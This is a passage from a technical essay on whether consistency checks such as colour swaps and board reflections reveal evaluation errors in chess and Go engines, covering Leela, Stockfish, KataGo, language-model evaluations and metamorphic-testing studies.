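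Suppose a sample contains 10,000 easy positions, of which 1% break the rule and 0.1% have wrong verdicts, and 10,000 hard positions, for which both rates are 10%. Suppose also that violations and errors are unrelated within each group. Of the 1,100 positions that break the rule, about 9% have wrong verdicts, compared with about 5% of the rest. Violations seem to nearly double the risk of error, although they give no further information about error once someone knows which positions are hard.

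The check can still be useful, since a user may have no other way of recognising a hard position. But if the user can see that it is queen against rook, the gap has to provide information beyond that. The controls should therefore match the violating positions on features a user can observe. Matching on the true result as well would help explain where the errors come from, but it would no longer show whether the check helps a user, who doesn't know the result.

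Difficulty depends on more than how far ahead the engine must look. Haque (2021) sorted endgame positions by decision depth, which for a won position is the number of half-moves to checkmate. The network's accuracy without search depended more on how many positions had a given decision depth than on the depth itself. The tic-tac-toe study likewise found that AlphaZero's values were poor for positions it had rarely or never visited. Unfamiliar positions may therefore increase both the gap and the error. Familiarity is hard to match in middlegames, but how often the same pawn structure occurs in a large game database is a rough substitute.

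### Agreement that comes from the method

The recommended-move check is itself a slightly deeper search, because the engine spends all 400 nodes of its second search on the position after the chosen move. If the reference is a much longer search, the gap and the error will almost inevitably agree to some extent, because both measure how the evaluation changes with more searching.

The first verdict also appears in both measurements. Let s be the first verdict, r the verdict after the move with its sign reversed, and l the reference. The tester compares the inconsistency, s − r, with the estimated error, s − l. If all three were independent, equally noisy estimates of the same value, these differences would still have a correlation of 0.5, even though the reference would be no more accurate than the verdict it was used to check.

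A tester can separate the benefit of the rule from the benefit of the extra search by searching the original position with 800 nodes, the same total that the check uses. If the change in evaluation from 400 to 800 nodes predicts errors equally well, the tester can skip the check and search longer. Pawnless boards allow a cleaner test, because the tester can measure the gap among seven of the eight equivalent boards and the error on the eighth, so that no evaluation appears in both measurements. A positive correlation would then mean that the engine is generally unreliable in positions with large gaps.

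Even a very long search can miss the error if it uses the same network. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Go, where exact methods can solve some endgames. In a position that KataGo could win with certainty, it searched 200,000 nodes without finding the only winning move and put its chance of winning at 30–34%. A tester who used that search as the reference would record almost no error for a quick verdict of 32%, and would dismiss a violation there as a false alarm.

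A shallow search is an even worse reference. Stockfish found no forced mate at depth 12 in the forced-move positions in *Beyond Accuracy*. But when the researchers rechecked 2,179 of the language models' answers at depth 18, 224 were for positions with a forced mate. The tester should use tablebases where they exist and otherwise report results for at least two engines, since a correlation that appears only when an engine is checked against itself is weak evidence.

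Positions that a genetic algorithm has optimised for large gaps belong in a separate analysis, because they don't represent ordinary play.

### Comparison with cheaper warning signs

An engine's ordinary output already contains hints that a verdict may be wrong. The verdict may be close to the boundary between two results, it may have shifted as the search deepened, or the two best moves may have nearly equal scores. These hints come from a single search, while a consistency check usually needs a second one.

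Fluri and colleagues found a case outside chess where such a hint might have been enough. They tested a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a breach of human rights, and paraphrased one randomly chosen fact in each case. The decision flipped only when the original prediction was close to 50%, so that prediction alone showed which decisions were fragile. When they instead paraphrased the fact the model treated as most important, half of its "no breach" decisions flipped, and the hint was much less reliable.

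In chess, the relevant boundary depends on how the verdict will be used. If a user wants to know who stands better, verdicts near 0 are doubtful. If the user wants to know whether a position is won or drawn, a verdict of 0.5 is more doubtful than a verdict of 0, which may describe a completely safe draw. Leela's draw probability helps show whether a verdict of 0 does describe a safe draw.

For a fair comparison, each warning sign should flag the same number of positions. If there are 120 violations, the tester can also take the 120 positions whose verdicts shifted most during the search and see which group contains more errors. Even if the violations contain fewer errors, the gap might still add information. To check, the tester could fit a simple statistical model that predicts error from the signs that require less computation, fit a second that also includes the gap, and compare their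 predictions on games not used to fit either model. Because the consistency check doubles the computation for every verdict, it should improve those predictions noticeably to justify its use.

### The closest published work

Fluri and colleagues and Martin and colleagues measured gaps, but neither group measured the error of individual verdicts. *Beyond Accuracy* measured both, but it compared averages for six language models, which can't show which of a model's verdicts to distrust. The tic-tac-toe study had the true value of every position, but it examined inconsistency between a program's preferred move and its value estimate for the same position.

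Haque and colleagues came closest to running this test on a chess engine. They compared Leela's moves with the tablebase result in about 20.6 million four-piece positions. With 400 search steps per move, the stronger of two networks played a move that changed the result only 714 times. Without search, it did so 47,581 times, or in 0.23% of positions. The tablebase gives exact labels for this kind of error, and far more of them than any middlegame study could provide. But to save work, the researchers treated symmetric positions as one, so they had no differences between symmetric positions to compare with the errors. They leave checking whether Leela's decisions are consistent across such positions to future work.

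A tester could add that missing half by running the network on the reflected version of every position, which is valid because none of them allows castling. About 7,300 of the mistakes the network made without search were in endings with no pawns either, so all eight versions of the board can be used there. For middlegames, Fluri and colleagues have already published the positions and gaps, so a tester could specify the comparison in advance and go straight to choosing controls and obtaining reference verdicts.

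## Whether more inconsistency has gone with more error in practice

The published evidence is mixed. Leela becomes more consistent as it searches more and gets stronger, but two equally strong engines differ widely in how often they are inconsistent. A few studies have checked individual positions against a more accurate evaluator, but some of them looked mainly at positions where the program had already made a mistake.

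### One engine with more search

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check on Leela with search budgets from one node (no search) to 3,200 nodes. For positions from master games, the table shows how often playing Leela's recommended move changed its evaluation by more than each threshold.

| Nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
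| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 200 | 26.8% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | <0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

Gaps above 0.25 became several hundred times rarer. The first 100 nodes cut the rate from 11.2% to 0.5%, and after that the improvement was steady but slow. Going from 400 to 3,200 nodes divided the number of violations by 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. Each doubling of the search therefore removed about 30% of the gaps above 0.05 and nearly half of those above 0.25.

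Leela also plays better with more nodes. According to the rating estimates Fluri and colleagues gave their critic, Leela gains about 300 points between 100 and 1,000 nodes. Over roughly the same range, gaps above 0.25 become about a fifth as common, so inconsistency falls as strength rises.

However, this compares seven settings of one engine, and any measure that improves with search would show the same pattern. Strength is also an average over whole games, so these rates don't show whether the engine's verdicts are worse on the 3 in 10,000 positions that still have a gap above 0.25 at 3,200 nodes than on the rest.

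Part of the trend would appear even if Leela's evaluations never got more accurate. Suppose Leela uses 300 of its 400 nodes on the move it ends up recommending. The second search starts after that move and examines many of the same positions again. As both searches grow, their averages converge because they rely on the same network's estimates of largely the same positions. If the network overrates those positions, both averages remain too high even as the gap between them closes.

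### Engines of equal strength

Fluri and colleagues also ran all four checks on Stockfish 15.1, once with its network and once with its older hand-written evaluation function, at search budgets that make it as strong as Leela with 400 nodes. They then ran the hand-written version with only 81,000 nodes, which makes it much weaker than the other three set-ups. The table gives the share of gaps above 0.05.

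| Rule | Leela, 400 nodes | Stockfish with network, 81,000 nodes | Stockfish hand-written, 4.1 million nodes | Stockfish hand-written, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour swap | 0.4% | 25.0% | 16.4% | 25.8% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 25.6% | 17.0% | 23.2% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 11.1% | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| Rotation and reflection, no pawns | 20.2% | 7.5% | 3.7% | 25.9% |

Stockfish and Leela, the engines in the first two columns, beat each other equally often. But Stockfish breaks the colour-swap rule about 60 times as often as Leela, and the rule for pawnless boards only about a third as often. The colour-swap difference is mostly due to Leela's input format.

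Fluri and colleagues warn that the percentages aren't directly comparable, because Stockfish's conversion to expected scores exaggerates its gaps. The conversion may also hide some gaps. If Stockfish rates both versions of a board as completely won, it gives 1 to each and the gap is zero, whereas Leela might give 0.90 to one and 0.96 to the other.

This may be why the choice of threshold determines which engine looks more consistent on pawnless boards. Leela has more gaps above 0.05, the two are nearly level at 0.1 (6.1% for Leela and 5.6% for Stockfish), and Stockfish has six times as many above 0.25 (3.6% against 0.6%). Almost half of Stockfish's violations on these boards are larger than 0.25, compared with about 3% of Leela's.

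Anyone who wants a single consistency score for each engine also has to decide how much each rule counts. If the score is a weighted average of the colour-swap and pawnless-board rates at the 0.05 threshold, Stockfish ranks as more consistent when the colour swap gets less than about a third of the weight, and Leela does when it gets more. Nothing about the engines' strength favours one weighting over the other.

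The two versions of Stockfish with 81,000 nodes are easier to compare, since they share a search method, a budget and a conversion to expected scores. The version with the network would win a large majority of games between them. But their colour-swap rates are almost the same, and the weaker version does slightly better on recommended moves. The stronger version does clearly better only on forced moves and pawnless boards.

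Fluri and colleagues take the results as slight evidence that the number of nodes searched matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation function does. That would explain why the hand-written version with 4.1 million nodes is more consistent than the equally strong network version on three of the four rules. If so, a low violation rate may partly reflect how long an engine searched, regardless of how well it evaluates positions.

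### Six language models

The most direct comparison of consistency and accuracy in chess comes from tests of language models. *Beyond Accuracy*, first posted in December 2025, asked six models to score positions in centipawns and compared their scores with those of Stockfish 16.1 at depth 10. Newer models have since replaced all six.

The study measured gaps under five changes: a colour swap, a left-right reflection, a half-turn of a pawnless board, a switch from standard chess notation to a description in words, and a single legal move. The table gives "agreeing pairs" as a share of all pairs. A pair agrees if both scores are ordinary and they differ by no more than 300 centipawns. The column without rotation combines the colour swap, the reflection and the change of notation.

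| Model | Error against Stockfish (centipawns) | Average gap without rotation | Average gap with rotation | Agreeing pairs without rotation | Agreeing rotated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 194 | 280 | 78% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 186 | 655 | 81% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 207 | 311 | 70% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 253 | 402 | 82% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 586 | 640 | 40% | 3.6% |
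| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 637 | 719 | 44% | 10.6% |

Without rotation, the average gap ranks the models in the same order as their error, except that the top two trade places. With n models and a difference d between each model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.94

That correlation is very high, and only 6 of the 720 possible orders of six models would match the accuracy ranking at least as well. But much of the agreement comes from Gemini and Grok, which do much worse than the others on both measures. Among the other four models, the correlation is 0.8, and 4 of the 24 possible orders would match at least as well.

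The average gap also partly measures accuracy. For the pairs one move apart, the study compared the change in a model's score with the change in Stockfish's, so that part needs the answer key that a consistency check is supposed to do without. Excluding these pairs lowers the correlation to 0.89, because Gemini and Grok swap ranks by a margin of two centipawns.

Including rotation lowers the correlation to 0.66, mostly because GPT-5.1 drops from first to fifth in consistency. As described earlier, only GPT-5.1's average includes most of its failures on rotated boards. The last column of the table also counts missing answers and claimed checkmates as failures. By that measure every model does badly, and Grok, the least accurate of the six, does best.

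The models seem to have misread the rotated boards before judging them. They declined to score rotated positions 1,367 times, compared with 355 times for the same boards before rotation. In 1,324 of the refusals on rotated boards, they called the position illegal, and in 818 they said that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. The rotation gaps therefore reflect difficulty reading unfamiliar notation more than difficulty judging chess.

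Unanswered pairs affect the results for the other changes too. Kimi had by far the smallest average gap under reflection, but it left 109 of the 500 pairs unanswered, and its share of agreeing pairs was below those of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. Ranking the models by agreeing pairs, with rotation left out, gives a correlation with accuracy of only 0.54. This ranking is a little unfair to Kimi, since most of its failed calls came from request limits. Still, the correlation can range from 0.54 to 0.94 depending on how a tester treats the missing answers and which changes count.

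Depth 10 is a shallow reference, but it's probably good enough to separate an average error of 330 centipawns from one of 736. It's less convincing for the top two models, whose average errors differ by only 32 centipawns.

One pair of positions from the study shows why a ranking of models doesn't settle which score to trust. Stockfish scored the original position at −447 centipawns for White and the colour-swapped one at +425. DeepSeek gave −150 and +150, which satisfies the colour-swap rule perfectly, but both scores are off by about 300. Claude gave −450 to both, missing the rule by 900. That gap does reveal a serious error, and DeepSeek is closer to Stockfish over the two positions together. But Claude's score for the original position was within 3 centipawns of Stockfish's, much closer than DeepSeek's.

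### Suspected mistakes in Go

Finding out whether large gaps mark real errors requires judging individual positions. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this for Go, a game in which two players place stones to surround territory, in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They added one or two meaningless stones to positions from real games, usually deep inside territory that one player already controlled. The extra stones shouldn't change who is winning, so if a program's evaluation changes, it has probably made a mistake.

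Their judge was the strongest available program, KataGo, searching 800 positions for each decision. A case counted only if it met these conditions:

- The judge's estimates of the winning chance before and after the change differed by at most 0.1.
- The program under test was within 0.15 of the judge on the original position.
- It was off by at least 0.5 on the changed position.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the tested program's own estimates differ by at least 0.25. The researchers set similar conditions for moves, where the program had to choose a good move before the change and a losing one after it.

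The judge could make the same mistake as the program under test, especially when both used KataGo's network. Lan and colleagues therefore used the relation between the positions to correct the judge. They had it also examine the original position's best move in the changed position, and kept the higher of the two estimates.

The test covered four programs, run without search, on 99 games. The table shows the average number of positions the method tried per game for each program. The method found a failure in at least 92% of games for every program, so a higher number generally means that failures were harder to find.

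| Program | Positions tried for a wrong winning chance | Positions tried for a wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 6,152 | 128,228 |
| Leela Zero | 37,533 | 17,218 |
| ELF OpenGo | 11,108 | 16,387 |
| CGI | 40 | 16,495 |

KataGo is much stronger than the other three programs and won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero, the Go program that preceded Leela Chess Zero. It was also by far the hardest to trick into a wrong move. But Leela Zero and ELF were harder to trick into misjudging who was winning. Strength depends directly on choosing good moves, and a program can do that even when its estimates of who is winning are unreliable. Four programs are too few to establish a general rule, but these results are a reason not to use a program's strength as a measure of how accurate its estimates are.

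KataGo made fewer mistakes with 50 simulations (search steps) than with no search, but 5 simulations didn't help. In tests on 19 games that the program AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, adding a single stone produced a wrong move in 84% of games without search, in all of them with 5 simulations, and in 21% with 50. Adding two stones still produced a wrong move in 68% of games with 50 simulations. The increase between no search and 5 simulations is only three games, but it suggests that a small amount of search doesn't necessarily correct a network's mistake.

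Three amateur players then looked at 100 of the cases. They agreed that the added stones were meaningless in all of them, quickly in 90% and after longer thought and discussion in the rest. They could also see that every wrong move by a network without search turned a win into a loss. They could confirm this for only 70% of the wrong moves by programs with search, because those mistakes were subtler.

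This is good evidence that a large gap can expose a real mistake by a program far stronger than the people checking it. It doesn't show how often large gaps expose mistakes, because the method kept only cases that the judge had already called errors. A tester would also need to know how many large gaps the judge dismissed and how many errors occurred without a large gap. There were also about 600,000 possible changed positions to search per game, so finding a failure in nearly every game doesn't mean that failures are common.

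### Small games with known values

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* describes training AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, four-by-four tic-tac-toe, and Connect Four, where its verdicts could be compared with exact answers. The researchers tried to improve those verdicts by changing the training in two ways to make AlphaZero more consistent.

One change uses the symmetry of the board. For each position in a training game, the program evaluates several rotated, reflected or colour-swapped versions and picks the one whose estimated value differs most from the original's. It then trains on both positions, using the actual result of the game as the right answer. The other change makes the program sometimes choose its move by comparing its value estimates for the resulting positions instead of following its search, which pushes its move preferences and value estimates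 to agree.

In tic-tac-toe, the researchers measured the squared error, which is 4 when the program is certain of a win in a lost position. With both changes, the average error on positions that training had neglected fell from 1.44 to 0.64. Errors above 3 became about seven times rarer, falling to 0.6% of positions. Each change also helped on its own, but less than the two together.

Training for consistency did reduce error here, but every added position came with the result of a real game, so the program was learning more than to agree with itself. The training that Fujimoto and colleagues studied, which made values agree from step to step without using the final results, often produced worse values. The improvement here may have come from the extra results, with the gap only determining where they were added. The researchers didn't test whether choosing by the gap worked better than adding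 a randomly chosen symmetric version.

In the larger games they couldn't check every position, so they looked for endgame positions where the original AlphaZero was badly wrong:

| Game | Positions | Average squared error, original | Average squared error, new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-by-four tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 |

The reductions of 55% and 45% probably exaggerate the improvement. If a tester selects positions because one program fails on them, almost any other program will look better there. The researchers reduced this problem in the four-by-four game by requiring three separately trained copies of AlphaZero to fail on each position, but a random sample would still be a fairer test.

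A further tic-tac-toe result seems to contradict the idea that consistency and accuracy go together. The researchers trained another version of AlphaZero from random starting positions so that its training covered all parts of the game. This version made the fewest large errors, but its move preferences and values disagreed more than the original program's did, by roughly a quarter when calculated from the reported percentages.

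I don't think this counts for much, because the measure of disagreement can penalise a perfect program. It converts the values of the available moves into probabilities by giving each move a weight of e^v, where v is its value, and compares those probabilities with the program's move preferences. Suppose one move wins and four draw. Even with exactly correct values, the winning move gets a probability of only

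e¹ / (e¹ + 4e⁰) ≈ 0.40

A perfect player would choose that move every time, and the measured disagreement would be ln(1/0.40), or about 0.9. The original AlphaZero averaged 0.975 on the Connect Four positions where it was badly wrong. The measure therefore counts some confidence in the right move as inconsistency.

### Engines that correct themselves

If discrepancies between verdicts help reveal error, an engine should be able to use them to play better. Stockfish's developers have tried this and measured the result over hundreds of thousands of games.

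Their method is called correction history. While Stockfish searches, it compares its quick evaluation of a position with the search result and keeps a running record of the difference for each pawn structure. If search results are repeatedly lower than the quick evaluation, Stockfish lowers its evaluation of the next position with the same pawn structure. Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* describes the first version, in which deeper searches count for more and no correction can exceed 32 of the engine's internal units, a small fraction of a pawn.

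Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20241012-1430* (2024) reports that the developers later added a record based on the last two moves. Stockfish normally stops examining a position if its evaluation is already far better than it needs to be. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346* (2025) describes a change that requires a larger margin where the correction history suggests that the evaluation is unreliable.

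The gains below follow from the published wins, losses and draws:

| Change | Gain in fast games | Gain in slower games |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by pawn structure | 1.2 Elo | 1.6 Elo |
| Correction by the last two moves | 0.8 Elo | 1.6 Elo |
| Larger margin where corrections suggest doubt | 0.7 Elo | 1.4 Elo |

These improvements are tiny. A gain of 1.6 Elo means about 46 more wins than losses in 10,000 games, and the margin of error for the first change is about 1 Elo either way. The true gains may be smaller, because the developers stop a test once the results are good enough. For comparison, Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18.

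The gains still matter for the question of error because the corrections carry over to new positions. A discrepancy in one position is evidence about the engine's evaluation of another with the same pawns. This works only for errors that a search can uncover, not for shared error. The records also overlap. In January 2025 the developers removed one of them and slightly strengthened the others, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250126-2141* (2025) reports that the engine passed its tests for loss of strength.

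KataGo, a Go engine, uses related ideas. Its network predicts how far its own estimate is likely to be from what a search will find over the next few moves, and the search can give uncertain estimates less weight. KataGo can also average its network's output over rotated and reflected boards. *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, by KataGo's developer lightvector, attributes a gain of roughly 75 Elo to all of that version's search improvements together. No published figure seems to show what either feature contributes alone.

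Lan and colleagues tested a similar kind of averaging, but measured robustness instead of strength. They noticed that KataGo's network relied too much on the most recent move, so they reordered the last few moves and averaged the network's preferences over the two orderings. The share of games in which one meaningless stone caused a wrong move fell from 84% to 58%, and with two stones from 100% to 89%.

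Making an engine more consistent doesn't always make it noticeably stronger. Stockfish once used a weight of 122 for White and 185 for Black in one of its correction records. A developer replaced both with 154, arguing that swapping the colours should ideally leave the engine's choice of move unchanged. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20241208-1852* (2024), the new version passed tests designed to detect a loss of strength. It scored about 0.4 Elo better in fast games and 0.5 in slower ones, but the margin of error was about 1 Elo, so the change could have made the engine slightly stronger or slightly weaker, or had no effect.

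## Stockfish inconsistencies that disappear with deeper search

In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Manuel Méndez and three co-authors ran consistency checks on Stockfish 15, found many violations, and presented them as issues with the engine. Martin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same numbers, but concluded that the violations don't indicate a bug in Stockfish. They attribute the violations to how chess engines search, and they say deeper search removes them.

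### Repeating the experiment

The original study let Stockfish look only 10 half-moves ahead, in a mixture of random positions, endgames, checkmate problems and real games. It counted a violation only when two evaluations x and y differed by more than an absolute threshold in centipawns and also by more than a relative one, which limits

|x − y| / (|x| + |y|)

Flagging two scores only when their difference exceeds both an absolute and a relative threshold avoids flagging trivial differences near zero, as a relative threshold alone would. Scores of 700 and 1,000 also pass at a relative threshold of 0.25, because their difference divided by their sum is 300/1,700, or about 0.18.

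Martin and colleagues reran the original code. They found that 30.93% of colour-swapped pairs broke the rule with thresholds of 0.05 and 10 centipawns, and 10.48% did with thresholds of 0.5 and 100 centipawns. Running Stockfish twice on one processor thread gave identical results, so chance didn't cause the gaps. Individual violations were less stable than the overall rates. The original study found four violations in the sixth game of the 2021 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi. The rerun found one, and Stockfish 16 produced none.

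The researchers suspected that depth 10 was too shallow to be useful, and asked four titled players, including two grandmasters, about it. All four said it wasn't enough for any purpose. One said that preparing for games requires at least depth 30. Another said that chess.com's version of Stockfish, which searches to depth 18, is not bad but can definitely make mistakes.

### Changing the depth and the positions

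On the original positions, deeper search made two of the rules fail more often, although Martin and colleagues had expected it to reduce violations. The table shows the change in violation rate from depth 10, averaged over all thresholds.

| Positions and new depth | Colour swap | Left-right reflection | Recommended move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole original dataset, depth 15 or 20 | +6.9 points | −1.9 points | +5.9 points |
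| Its 600 or so real-game positions, depth 20 | −7.7 points | −6.9 points | −7.2 points |

Using only real-game positions didn't help much on its own either. At depth 10, the average rate of colour-swap violations stayed about the same, though the rate at the loosest thresholds fell from about 10% to about 1%. The rates dropped sharply only with both real positions and greater depth.

A further test used 21,000 positions from Lichess games, taken at moves 10, 20, 30 and 40, with players ranging from amateurs to top grandmasters. At depth 20, left-right reflection produced violations in 3.4% of cases on average, and in almost none once the absolute threshold passed 30 centipawns. The other rules gave similar results. Changing to Stockfish 16 lowered the rates a little further but mattered less than the depth and the positions.

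Finally, the researchers took 200 realistic positions from the original dataset and let Stockfish search with no depth limit for up to 15 minutes. In every case the violations eventually stopped. They conclude that every position has a depth beyond which Stockfish's evaluations agree.

A sample of 200 positions can't establish that. With no exceptions in 200, the true share of exceptions could still be as high as about 1.5%, and large gaps in Leela's evaluations were rarer than that even at 400 nodes. The searches were also finite, so nobody knows whether the agreement would have lasted in longer ones. In one of the study's own examples, a long run of agreement did end.

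### The Carlsen position

At depth 20, Stockfish 15 scored the Magnus Carlsen position mentioned earlier at +0.66 and its colour-swapped version at −2.17. In *Metamorphic Testing, Reproducibility, and a Curious Chess Engine Mystery*, Mathieu Acher, who co-wrote the replication, describes these scores as a slight advantage for White and a decisive one for Black. But both scores are from White's point of view, and the original White plays Black in the swapped version, so −2.17 there is equivalent to +2.17 in the original position.

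Both evaluations put the same player ahead, but they differ by 1.51 pawns, which exceeds even the thresholds of 0.5 and 100 centipawns. Leela's conversion formula gives expected scores of about 0.40 and 0.75.

Martin and colleagues repeated the comparison at every depth up to 30, using thresholds of 0.25 and 25 centipawns. From depth 2 onward, the pair broke the rule at depths 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 20, 22 and 24. It passed at every depth from 12 to 19, so a tester who stopped at 19 would have concluded that the inconsistency had disappeared. A tester who tried only odd depths would also have missed the last three violations.

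From depth 25 to 30 the two evaluations agreed again. Readers can tell only from the study's graph, not its text, whether they settled closer to +0.66 or +2.17. The renewed agreement alone therefore doesn't show which evaluation was wrong at depth 20.

### Why the order of moves matters

Engine programmers had discussed such differences years earlier. In *strange : evaluation differs with colors reversed*, tissatussa asked why Stockfish scored a position differently after a colour swap, and other forum members suggested checking the evaluation function without any search. One of them tried this with Stockfish 8 and got +0.70 before the swap and −0.70 after it, as the rule requires. Another also got matching scores for left-right reflections. The evaluation function, then still written by hand, was symmetric in these positions, so the differences had to come from the search.

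The difference starts with the list of legal moves, which Stockfish builds by reading the squares of the board in a fixed order. Suppose it reads each row from the a-file to the h-file, and White can advance a pawn from c3 or g3. Stockfish lists the c-pawn's move first. After a left-right reflection, the c-pawn stands on f3 and the g-pawn on b3, so the original g-pawn's move comes first. A colour swap likewise reverses the order for pieces on different rows.

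Stockfish tries promising moves first, so it doesn't search the moves in exactly this order. But early in the search it has little information about which moves are promising, and when moves seem equally good, it tries them in the original order.

Martin and colleagues explain how move order affects alpha-beta search. A good move narrows the range of scores that could still affect the engine's choice, so the engine can skip more of the remaining possibilities. If that move comes later in the list, the range narrows later and the engine skips different possibilities.

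This explanation is incomplete. Plain alpha-beta search skips only what can't affect the result, so it reaches the same score whatever order it searches the moves in. According to an answer to the programming question *can a transposition table cause search instability*, better move ordering causes no instability in a simple alpha-beta search, but real engines are more complicated because they add other techniques.

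One of these is to spend less effort on moves far down the list. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions*, most engines that do this search the first three or four moves to full depth and many of the others less deeply. The engine Weiss, for example, shortens the search of an ordinary move by

1.35 + ln(depth) × ln(move number) / 2.75

half-moves. At depth 10, that is about 2.5 half-moves for the fourth move and 3.9 for the twentieth. If the point of a move appears only at the end of a long line, the engine may see it when the move is fourth and miss it when the move is twentieth. Engines normally search a late move again at greater depth if the short search makes it look good, but that doesn't help when the short search misses the point.

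The transposition table, where an engine stores results for positions it has already examined, also causes differences. A deep search may find a tactic and store it there. A later, shallower search of the same position can then use the stored result, unless another entry has overwritten it. The order of the moves affects which results are available at a given time.

Stockfish developer zamar named both of these mechanisms in *SF 1.9.1 question about search()*, a discussion of an early version of the engine. He agreed that the search was very unstable but didn't think this was bad, because the same selective methods let the engine search deeply in little time. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Color Flipping* compares the result to the butterfly effect, since a minor difference in order can grow enormously during a search.

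### Forcing the same order

To test this explanation, Martin and colleagues made two modified versions of Stockfish. The first sorted the legal moves in the original position by an arbitrary rule, and the second put the corresponding moves in the transformed position in the same order. For example, if c3–c4 came first on the original board, f3–f4 came first on its left-right reflection. They counted a gap as explained by move order if it had existed with unmodified Stockfish and was exactly zero with the modified versions.

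| Rule and positions | Gaps removed at depth 10 | Gaps removed at depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour swap, random positions | 95.4% | 10.0% |
| Colour swap, Lichess positions | 64.45% | 4.94% |
| Left-right reflection, random positions | 95.4% | 9.68% |
| Left-right reflection, Lichess positions | 67.76% | 5.37% |

Move order is a convincing explanation at depth 10, because the researchers changed only the order and most of the gaps vanished. The evidence is much weaker at depth 20. Martin and colleagues report that move order explains about half the differences at that depth, if a difference counts as explained whenever the remaining gap is below 0.4 pawns. That standard is easy to meet, because the median gap after a colour swap was only 0.06 pawns in the Lichess positions and zero in the random ones.

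I suspect the transposition table accounts for some of the remaining inconsistencies. The experiment equalised the order in which Stockfish lists its moves, but didn't control which stored results the engine overwrites. Differences in what it overwrites have more time to accumulate in a longer search.

At depth 20, the two evaluations differed by at least 100 in more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess positions. In all of these random positions, Stockfish had found a forced checkmate in only one of the two versions. These few cases make up most of the average gap. For random positions, they contribute at least 3 to the mean of 3.66, while the median was zero. They may also explain why deeper search failed to help on the original dataset, since a deeper search has more chances to find a mate on one board and miss it on the other.

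Using the same order reduced these gaps to less than 0.4 in about 45% of the random cases and 60% of the Lichess ones. Martin and colleagues couldn't explain the remaining cases, which make up about 2% of all the random positions and 0.2% of all the Lichess ones. Those they sampled tended to have very high scores already.

A mate found on only one of the two boards is unusually informative because it suggests which verdict to trust. In the Lichess forum discussion *So “forced” means “irresistible in practice” but not “irresistible in theory”*, one participant says Stockfish's mates are guaranteed in practice, though not necessarily proven. If the other verdict was +9, Stockfish had still picked the right winner, but if it was close to zero, Stockfish had missed a win.

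### A feature or a bug?

Martin and colleagues call the violations "a feature, not a bug". This is reasonable as advice to Stockfish's programmers. Acher writes that they could make Stockfish order moves symmetrically, but this would slow the engine and complicate its code. It might not make the evaluations more accurate either. If both searches of the Carlsen position considered the moves in the same order, Stockfish might return +0.66 twice or +2.17 twice. The pair would then pass the check, because the check can't detect an error that both evaluations share.

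Whatever caused the gap of 1.51 pawns, at least one of the two evaluations at depth 20 is off by 0.75 pawns or more. How much this matters to a user may depend on the game. One player whom Martin and colleagues interviewed said that an advantage of 0.3 pawns can be significant in a quiet opening, while another would accept a loss of five pawns in a chaotic position where people can't find the computer's moves.

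For this reason, I think Martin and colleagues go too far when they say that depth 10 may lead to "false violations". The violation is real, and it is a false alarm only for someone who was going to search much deeper anyway. For someone who has to stop at depth 10, it correctly shows that the evaluation needs more search, even though the engine's code doesn't need fixing.

The order of moves can also decide a game. In sje's forum thread *Position flipping*, a programmer who posts as ibid describes an engine for giveaway chess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. The engine used another kind of search, in which the order of moves breaks ties, and relied on stored openings that led to positions it could solve in under 10 million nodes. One day it reached such a position with the colours swapped, examined 50 million nodes, ran out of memory, played a random move and lost. Its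 author changed it so that it always treats itself as White.

Swapping the colours exposes programming bugs when testers apply it to the evaluation function alone. In tissatussa's thread, a developer of the engine Komodo describes a bug involving a queen and a rook lined up behind a pawn. The code checked only the first of the two pieces it found, so it counted an attack through the pawn on one board, where it found the queen first, but not on the flipped board, where it found the rook first. In the thread on flipping positions, another programmer reports catching three bugs by flipping 17,000 positions. The engine Crafty has a built-in test for such asymmetries in *evtest.c*.

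The benefits can be small. The Komodo developer says that fixing such minor bugs rarely adds much playing strength. Marco Costalba, one of Stockfish's developers, wrote in 2013 that he hadn't used the engine's position-flipping command once in years.

### How to sort violations

A tester who finds a violation can work out what kind it is in a few steps, starting with the ones that take the least computation:

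1. **Compare the evaluations without search.** If the programmers meant the evaluation function to be symmetric and the two numbers differ, look for a bug. In a neural network without built-in symmetry, the difference may come from training. If the numbers match, the search is responsible.
2. **Put both verdicts on one player's scale and see whether both are winning.** With Leela's formula, +6 and +10 pawns are only about 0.04 apart in expected score, so the gap rarely matters. The same goes for +10 and a forced mate, unless the tester is checking how well the engine finds mates.
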